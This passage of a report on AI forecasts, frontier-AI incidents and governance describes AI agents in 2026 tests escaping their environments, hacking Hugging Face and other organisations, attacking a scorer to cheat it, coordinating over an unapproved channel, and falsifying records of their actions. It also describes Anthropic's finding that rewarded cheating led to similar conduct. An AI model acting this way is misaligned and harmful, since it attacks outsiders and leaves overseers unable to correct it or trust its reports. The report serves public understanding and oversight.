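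METR's study of Anthropic changed their minds most. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8, AI's share of a doubling if the causes multiply each other. In August, the group's forecasts had all put the chance of such a speed-up by November at 4% or less.

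They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
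| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's part would be between about 1.2 and 2.4. A value near the bottom of that range would remove most of the surprise that led to the forecast change. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of the published study. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would undermine the main conclusions.

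The group's forecast dates have also moved both later and earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. In February, Kokotajlo expected full automation of programming in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a developer would value more than all its human programmers had moved to mid-2028. Frequent revision is desirable in forecasters who follow the evidence, but it suggests the November dates could easily move again.

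OpenAI's own target is close to these dates. The company said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because an ambitious target helps a company attract staff and investors, and the company loses little by missing it. But a regulator can still learn from it what the company is trying to build, and by when.

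### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

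The largest error concerned mathematical discovery. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Earlier forecasts had also been too late, by smaller margins. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

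Famous predictions by people in the industry have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five of them by September 2026 and found that one came true, an AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were all too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021;
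- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its score is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are in general. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Hinton's error was larger. A radiologist does more than read scans, and software that reads them well still has to fit into the way a hospital works.

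A good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term view is right. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for 2025 were close on four of five benchmarks, and people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The forecasters misjudged AI's effects on revenue and public opinion. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

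### Already here, near or far off

People who say that human-level AI is already here can point to its breadth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that researchers who tested GPT-4 in 2023 saw "sparks" of general intelligence, because it could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Models have since solved problems that no mathematician could. Anyone would call a person with that range of skills generally intelligent, and it can seem unfair to keep raising the standard for machines.

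AI systems' skills are so uneven that it is hard to say whether they have reached human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests a strong version of the claim that they have against several families of definitions. It finds that the systems in a 2025 study fail the cognitive-profile definition, which requires an AI to equal an educated adult in every area, because they had severe gaps, above all in memory. Newer models may score higher, but they still fall short of the economic definition, since the best of them does worse than a professional on almost six in ten freelance projects. A scale describes such systems better than a yes or no. Morris and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that rates how well an AI performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do.

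The argument that human-level AI is near relies on a feedback loop. AI already does part of the work of AI research, so better models speed up the development of even better ones. If the loop is strong enough, the last stretch to human level could take months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

Critics doubt that AI can do the parts of research that nobody can grade automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When frontier agents wrote research papers for their evaluation project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a research team, but weaker evidence that it can't speed up research, because a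 team can work much faster with an AI that runs its experiments even if people still supply the ideas. Experiments also need computing power, and in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected its growth to slow.

Other researchers think human-level AI will need different methods. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, said in 2024 that the industry's fixation on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

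Some sceptical claims about AI have proved wrong over the past two years. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy", but it turned out to be right about AI's progress in mathematics. Todd counts four sources of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model. All four are still producing gains. The survey result is harder to judge because developers have kept changing their methods, and nobody can say whether a 2026 model is a scaled-up version of a 2025 approach or something new.

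Sceptics can make a more durable argument while accepting all the test results. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. The two disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much the scores mean. An AI that solves a famous mathematics problem does not refute Erdil's view, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether an AI has managed a hospital well.

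### Whether the threshold matters

Kapoor and colleagues think the date is the wrong thing to argue about. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast that transformation happens. For instance, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who believe superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks and with people who want existing institutions to stay as they are. They would ask which parts of a trial could be made faster without making it less safe.

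The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI as a normal technology, along with electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The record so far gives this view some support. AI has beaten most forecasts of its abilities, but Todd finds that it has had no large effect on economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. But customer spending on AI has grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted, and by the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

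Slow adoption by institutions also doesn't protect against every risk. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, but the developer can use it for AI research as soon as it is ready, and criminals can use it without any institution's approval. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay by Kapoor and colleagues is popular because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance. Kapoor and colleagues would not object to the urgency. They plan regular tests for the automation of AI research, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. The two sides mainly disagree about how large the consequences would be if AI passed the threshold.

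### How much the case for oversight depends on the date

Several reasons for oversight do not depend on human-level AI. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. No definition of AGI would cover that tool. It did harm, as the mole system might, because the people relying on it could not easily see its mistakes. Akerlof's lemons argument also applies at any level of capability.

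AI can become capable enough for dangerous misuse long before it reaches human level. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. A model could qualify as high risk if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create such a threat. GPT-5, released the same year, scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. A government that waited for a score of 100% before acting would have been too late to address this danger.

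Other reasons do depend on more advanced AI. People could lose control of a system only if it could plan and act well enough to evade their attempts to correct it. AI could speed up its own development dangerously only if it could do most of the work of research. Neither risk requires a system that meets all three definitions. A superhuman AI researcher that could not understand music or do physical work would be enough to speed up AI development dangerously, so a forecast of "AGI" may give the wrong date for the events that worry people most.

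The five-step argument's claims about users, developers and the value of outside checks therefore hold whether human-level AI comes in 2027, in 2060 or never. The claim that capability is outrunning oversight depends on how fast each is moving now, not on when human-level AI arrives. The forecasts matter most to the last step, in which a government decides how much expense and delay to accept and what to check first. If advanced AI is decades away, inspectors can concentrate on products already in use, such as the sepsis tool. If it is a year or two away, they also need access to what developers are building internally, because the most dangerous system may be unreleased.

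### Preparing before anyone knows the date

The usual argument for acting early is that oversight takes time to build and may be needed at short notice. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools now, which makes sense even for people who hope never to use them.

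Rough arithmetic shows why a sceptic might agree. Suppose an official gives the AI Futures Project a one in ten chance of being broadly right, and otherwise expects nothing dramatic before 2028. If the project is right, the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by then is about 50%, the middle of its range. The official's overall estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Preparation that takes more than a year has to start now to help in that case, and it is worth paying for if the harm it would then prevent is more than 20 times its cost. A $100 million inspection programme would have to prevent more than $2 billion in harm.

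The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how much harm preparation would prevent, because rules that guard against the wrong danger prevent nothing, however likely the real danger is. A legislature preoccupied with rogue machines, for example, could easily overlook the sepsis tool. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. Sinha wrote this in September, after President Trump proposed to the United Nations that frontier AI be renamed "super intelligence".

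Even specialists find it hard to list the right dangers in advance. OpenAI's 2023 framework for tracking catastrophic risks had four categories, and the company dropped one of them, persuasion, in April 2025. A law that had copied the list would have differed from the company's own practice within two years. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose in 2025, though the AI Digest forecasters had given that only a 30% chance.

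This is a strong objection to writing detailed technical requirements into law early. It is a much weaker objection to hiring inspectors, giving them the right to examine unreleased models, and requiring companies to report incidents, all of which would be useful whichever danger came first. Recruiting people who understand the models and getting them legal access can also take years, whereas a regulator can change a list of tests in weeks. However, lawmakers would then leave more to the regulator's discretion, which will worry anyone who thinks regulators tend to serve the industry or themselves.

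Lawmakers could also tie stricter duties to what a model can do instead of to a forecast. For example, closer inspection might begin once AI completes a set share of a developer's research without help. Nobody would then have to agree on a date or on what "human-level" means. But the figure for that share would have to come from inside the company, probably months before any product showed the change, and a developer that wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to report a low one.

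## Incidents and how AI companies have responded

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own. At least two of the affected organisations did not know about the break-in until the developer told them. The incidents are unusually good evidence of how well developers control their most capable models, because they come from internal tests that outsiders rarely see.

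### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. An autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal data. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face stopped the attack without help and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible.

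Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the order of events from OpenAI's later investigation:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 | The main part of the attack takes place |
| 16 | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
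| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were the intruders |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI (2026) explained that the attack came from an internal test of how well models can hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public models have. It ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out. They broke into Hugging Face and also used four accounts on four other services.

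The July announcement said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert on 19 July makes that literally true, but Hugging Face had published its own account three days before the alert. Someone who read only the July announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its own agents. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report with a fuller timeline and admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

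On the same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis which found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would not catch them cheating. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the analysis found that they already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some worked on falsifying records of their actions. Bryson's case for holding AI to account depends on logs like these, so investigators will need copies that the agents cannot reach.

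OpenAI limited the outside review to the period from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the break-in began in May. OpenAI's own report covers the longer period but leaves out the instructions its staff gave the agents. METR nevertheless called the access an excellent precedent, because OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

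OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, covering more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic says the review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them, and that two of the three organisations had not detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

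Meta followed on 5 August. A spokesperson for Irregular, the security company that ran the test, called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as at Anthropic (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

| Developer | Models | How they got online | Whose systems they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | They broke out of a closed environment | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
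| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Irregular's test environment had internet access by mistake | Three unnamed organisations |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | The same mistake | One unnamed company |

Independent evaluators are central to most proposals for overseeing AI, but an outside tester contributed to these incidents. Two developers had hired the same testing company, so one faulty set-up led to incidents at both. Evaluators that handle dangerous models therefore need checking too. The developers could also have guarded against the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, much as Boeing's software relied on a single sensor.

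The open internet connection allowed the models to attack strangers, but it doesn't explain why they did. Anthropic blames two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning. The testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The second is recklessness, since the models were willing to do damage to complete a narrow task. A separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, supports the second explanation. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

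Anthropic then tested what causes such behaviour. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many exercises and is rewarded for success. If an exercise is badly designed, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed this. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and interfered with its own scoring. The same model did not go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though it comes from simulations run by the developer itself. Anthropic does not think rewarding cheating is the only cause.

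The company already knew about the problem. In April it froze changes to its exercises for roughly a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Some faulty exercises still got through because human reviewers dismissed the automatic monitor's warnings as false alarms. Such mistakes are to be expected given the experiments on human review, but these reviewers were specialists at a company that was looking for exactly this fault.

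### What incident counts can show

The most familiar figures on harm from everyday AI use come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The two counts differ so much that neither can be a measure of how much harm AI does.

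Part of the rise in incidents must come from wider use. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic grew by more than a third in about a year. If incidents per user had stayed constant, that growth alone would have raised the count by the same proportion.

Changes in reporting also affect incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit. If half of the incidents at each stage got through, only one in 64 would reach the database. If 60% got through instead, the count would almost triple without any increase in harm.

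Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says closer media attention explains some of the rise (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a bias in the other direction, with journalists losing interest in AI failures as they become routine, and suggests that this missing coverage is probably the larger effect. The total therefore can't show whether AI has become more or less dangerous per use.

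Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed by their relationships with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use, including by criminals, have grown eightfold since 2022. Growing media interest in AI would tend to increase reports in every category, so it cannot fully explain these changes, although journalists' preference for certain subjects may also affect which incidents are reported.

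If Anthropic had kept quiet, the break-ins at the two organisations that noticed nothing would not have got past the first of the six stages. Financial reporting does not close this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies describe to the US securities regulator, and had to leave out private companies. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log every case in which an agent clearly acts against what its developers and users intend, and to submit the worst cases for independent investigation. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across all the major AI companies.

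### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) described it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but most of their staff did not sign it. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count of 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and notes that xAI was conspicuously absent.

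The letter asks only for US support in developing tools to slow frontier AI if that becomes necessary. It does not ask any company to slow down now. It doesn't say what the tools are, how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used them, or who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one.

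Some readers thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to today's break-ins or to the end of humanity. In thezvi's view, the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same letter. That is probably why so many senior people signed, but it also means that signing committed them to little.

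### The race as a two-firm game

The letter's main argument is that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly although all would gain by cooperating.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pace themselves or race. The numbers are invented. Each developer earns 10 if they stay level. If only one races, it takes business worth g = 4 from the other. Each developer that races also causes accidents, lawsuits and public anger that cost both developers h = 3. In each cell, A's result comes first and B's second.

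| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A races | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B paces, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by pacing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. Racing is better by g − h = 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although they would each get 10 if both paced.

The dilemma exists whenever h is greater than zero but less than g. If a developer expected to lose more from racing than it would gain from its rival, it would slow down without any agreement. The letter's argument therefore depends on the companies bearing too little of the harm to slow down on their own. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which is one reason for governments to care about the result even if the companies are content with it.

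A fine can make pacing better than racing. If a developer that races is caught with probability q and fined f, pacing is better when q·f is greater than g − h. With a fine of 2, the authorities would have to catch racers more than half the time. Someone would need a way to find out what a developer is training, so the letter's request for technical tools makes sense. A fine has no effect if nobody enforces it, as in the model by Alalawi and colleagues.

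Repetition can also help. Suppose A and B agree to pace, and each threatens to race permanently if the other races. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 6 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as each round matters at least one-seventh as much as the one before, which is a low threshold. But the threat works only if the developers can see each other's behaviour, and they train their models in private. It also fails if a developer believes that winning the present round would settle the contest, for instance because its AI would then improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up.

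In reality there are more than two developers, some of them in China, and an agreement among American companies would not bind the Chinese ones. Companies also have options between racing and stopping. A delay of a few weeks harms a company far less than leaving the market would, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong if it means that companies cannot slow down at all.

### Pauses and delays

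Several companies slowed down on their own after the incidents. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests until it had new protections in place, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

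OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy to halt development if a model reached a risk level it calls "critical", until it could build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July attack might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided whether it applied. Since the company did pause some training, this may have made little practical difference, but outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its promise or making a fresh decision that it could reverse at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

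The largest step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security and a better-aligned model, meaning one whose goals and conduct match what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

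The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The small figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors are not waiting. But it comes from a model built by a group whose forecasts have moved by a year or more within months.

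The estimate measures only one possible benefit, and Amodei gave a different reason for the delay. If the six-week delay prevents the theft of the model, or removes a fault like the recklessness that Anthropic found in July, it could matter far more than three days. But a pause by one company gives the rest of the world very little extra time, which supports the letter's argument that slowing the whole field takes coordination.

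### OpenAI's proposed limits

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

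Setting such a limit requires a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and unlike METR's tests it does not require a new set of long tasks every few months.

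Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI on the idea. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text predictions.

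That last objection is more serious because of Anthropic's own experiment, in which reinforcement learning on badly designed exercises taught a test model to cheat and attack other systems. A limit that encouraged more of this training could slow one kind of progress and make the resulting models harder to control. Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but testers could check his argument by comparing the abilities of models with similar perplexity.

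### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

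| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR employees | Staff of four organisations, each with an agreed scope |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even "narrow" redactions can matter a lot, as they did in METR's November study of research inside Anthropic.

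METR's staff at Anthropic also have less power than bank examiners. A government sends examiners into a bank and can order the bank to fix the problems they find. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can publish criticism but cannot demand anything. Still, they can see unreleased models and the company's daily work, which no test of a finished product would show. If agents attacked another company again, someone from outside might learn of it before the developer decided what to announce.

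### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

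The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

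Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. Either way, an OpenAI employee who discovers a problem now has reason to wonder how much it is safe to tell an evaluator. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator similarly worried about reporting undue pressure. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help, particularly if the evaluators had a say in it.

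### How open the developers are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent rating, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but few publish results for safety and fairness tests.

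The index rates openness, so a secretive company could have excellent safety practices and still score badly. The average can also fall because the index has added less open companies or harder questions. The 2025 scores came before the evaluators' arrival and the long incident reports of 2026, which may raise later scores. Still, the average fell while AI was becoming more capable and more widely used, and competition did not push companies to reverse the decline, because buyers in a lemons market cannot reward safety they cannot see.

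### Responsibility or self-interest

Critics of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter accused its signatories of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this charge and two others, that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. In June, when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

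The companies lobby for rules that would help them. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei has called for a crackdown, which he justifies partly by the danger of authoritarian governments having powerful AI. That danger may be real, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales. Meta is not neutral either. It is giving away the trained weights of some of its models, and its chief executive has published a long essay on AI governance that sets Meta apart from companies that keep their weights private.

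It is easier to see what a company sacrificed by acting than to establish its motives. Signing a letter that asks the government to prepare for a slowdown requires almost no sacrifice. Telling two organisations about break-ins they had never noticed embarrassed Anthropic, which could probably have stayed silent for a long time. Delaying a new model by six weeks costs money in a close race. The disclosure and the November delay are real evidence of responsibility, and the delay in particular counts against Giansiracusa's doubts. But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful AI company, so a better reputation may make up for some of what it lost.

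A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. An airline that supports strict maintenance rules because its cheaper rivals would struggle to meet them may still make flying safer. For OpenAI's limits or Anthropic's pacing mechanism, it is more useful to ask whether the rule would bind the company that proposed it, and who would do the measuring. A limit set just above the leading company's current model, for example, would barely restrict that company and could stop others from overtaking it.

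The companies' records also differ too much to support a single judgment. Anthropic searched for incidents after OpenAI's announcement and found them within two days, while OpenAI learned of a much larger attack only after the victim had made it public. If a country relied on self-regulation, each company would set its own standard and could change it at any time. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January, and it will decide for itself whether its security has improved enough.

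## How governments have responded, and how fast

Most of what AI developers do to manage risk is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies.

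### Why law arrives late

The best-known explanation comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that while a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

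Suppose ten clinics try the mole system. A regulator could easily demand changes at that stage, but ten clinics see too few melanomas for anyone to notice that the system often misses them on dark skin. Five years later the pattern is obvious, but 3,000 clinics now use the system, and many no longer employ anyone who can assess a mole without it.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technology that still works tolerably when people have misjudged it, and to avoid depending on a few very large units. A clinic that keeps a dermatologist on staff follows that advice. Frontier AI has mostly gone the other way, since a handful of companies train the leading models in enormous data centres.

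The pacing problem is about speed rather than timing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects evidence that computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts were reacting more slowly than in earlier decades. In one example, from American air pollution law, Congress tied local areas' clean-up duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original duties would have been absurd, as anyone who expected the science to advance could have foreseen.

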